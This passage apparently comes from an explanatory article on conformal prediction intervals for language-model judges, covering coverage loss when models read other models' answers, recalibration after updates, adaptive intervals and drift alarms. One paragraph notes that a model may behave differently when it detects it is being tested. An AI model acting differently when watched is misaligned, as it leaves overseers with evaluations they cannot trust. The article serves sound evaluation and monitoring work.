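Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how coverage changes when the prompt does. They calibrated 90% prediction sets for four open models while each model answered multiple-choice questions on its own. They then asked the same questions with added messages, presented as other models' answers. Coverage fell to 74% when the messages all supported the same wrong answer, and rose slightly above 90% when they disagreed or all supported the right one.

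Hu and Su point out that the lost coverage equals the share of correct answers that drop out of the prediction sets minus the share that enter them. In one of their three runs, 19.8% dropped out and 3.2% entered, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. This calculation requires knowing the correct answers, but it gives the exact loss for the threshold in use, whereas a total variation distance gives an upper limit on the loss for every possible threshold.

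Coverage again fell further on some questions than it did overall. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at questions on which it had low confidence but its sets usually still contained the right answer. Coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was 76%. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for one and fell to 61% for another. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, still fell to 63%.

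Reweighting had no effect because the questions were the same in both conditions, so every weight was 1. Calibrating on answers given after such messages restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. Calibrating this way also requires the researcher to know in advance what kind of messages the model will see.

These questions have correct answers, and Hu and Su did not test moral verdicts. But the same problem could arise wherever a model reads other opinions before judging, such as in a panel of models discussing a case. The human rating that the interval is meant to contain stays the same when the model reads those opinions, so any change they cause in the model's score also changes its error.

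A model may also answer differently when it detects that it is being tested, as it is during calibration. If this makes its errors smaller in calibration than in use, the intervals will be too narrow. Calibrating on real users' prompts in their original form removes some of the clues that a prompt is a test.

### Recalibrating after an update

When a company replaces its model, the old threshold still reflects the previous model's errors. The human ratings remain useful because they describe the scenarios, not the model. Mouzouni therefore recommends running the updated model on the same calibration set and computing a new threshold. This is cheap compared with collecting ratings. In Mouzouni's tests, ten answers from GPT-4.1 to every item in five benchmarks cost at most $84.

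The new threshold is valid for the new model on scenarios from the same population, provided that the new model was not trained on the calibration items. If it was, its errors on them may be unusually small. Mouzouni similarly warns that public benchmarks may appear in a model's training data, and advises anyone moving to a new domain to calibrate on a few hundred labelled cases from it. With 300 cases, the true coverage of a 90% interval typically differs from 90% by less than two percentage points. People's views may also change, so that the old ratings no longer match the judgements the company wants to predict.

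Shen's results suggest that calibration on one model does not transfer well to another. One correction for all models and both tests left an average gap of about 0.16 between stated confidence and accuracy. A separate correction for each test barely changed the gap, but a separate correction for each combination of model and test reduced it to 0.07.

The company can recalibrate only if it knows that the model has changed. Providers can change a model without changing its name, and a new instruction at the start of every prompt can have the same effect as a new model. Sending the model the same set of prompts every week would reveal many of these changes, but not changes in what users ask.

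### Adjusting the interval as ratings arrive

If human ratings keep arriving, the company can correct the interval without knowing what changed. Barber and colleagues describe a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, which makes the intervals wider when coverage is too low and narrower when it is too high. In its simplest form, the tolerated error rate for case $t$ is $\alpha_t$, and the next one is

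$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the rating and 0 if it covered it, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the tolerated rate by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

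The tolerated rate can't fall far below zero, because at zero or below the interval covers the whole scale and can't miss. So if the rate starts at 0.1, the interval misses in at most about 11.1% of the first 1,000 cases. This bound holds for any sequence of prompts, models and raters, including one designed to cause misses.

The guarantee is so general because it applies only to average coverage over a long run. It can therefore hold even if coverage is 96% on the neutral descriptions in the opening example and 76% on the stories.

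The method also needs a human rating after every judgement, which defeats the purpose of using a model to replace raters. An alternative is to have people rate a randomly chosen one in fifty cases and update the interval only after those. Because the choice is random, average coverage on the unrated cases should be similar in the long run, but the method would react to a change fifty times more slowly.

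### Judging a stream of interactions

Xie argues that statisticians should assess a deployed language model over its whole stream of interactions instead of one prompt at a time. Users respond to earlier answers, providers update the model, and the documents and tools it uses change, so exchangeability is hard to justify. Xie's article is a short discussion without experiments, but a simple calculation supports its main point.

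Suppose an interval covers the human rating for the first question in 90 of 100 conversations. In those 90, the user accepts the judgement and leaves. In the other ten, the user objects and rephrases the question three times, and the interval misses each time. The conversations then contain 130 judgements, and the interval misses on 40 of them. Coverage across all judgements is therefore 69%, though a test on first questions alone would correctly give 90%.

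Xie proposes to summarise each interaction with a score, such as whether a person corrected the answer, and to raise an alarm when the scores move away from their usual pattern. The betting game used earlier for confidence sequences can provide such an alarm. The bettor starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 1.9 after each miss and by 0.9 after each success, and resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. As long as misses are independent and have a probability of at most 10%, the money takes at least 1,000 rated cases on average to reach 1,000 units. If coverage drops to 81%, as in the opening example, the average falls to somewhat under 200 cases.

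Xie suggests that when an alarm goes off, the company may need to suspend its old guarantee and build a new one from data collected after the change. The alarm can't protect judgements made before it. If people rate one case in fifty, 200 rated cases correspond to 10,000 judgements, all issued with intervals that had a stated coverage of 90% but an actual coverage of 81%.
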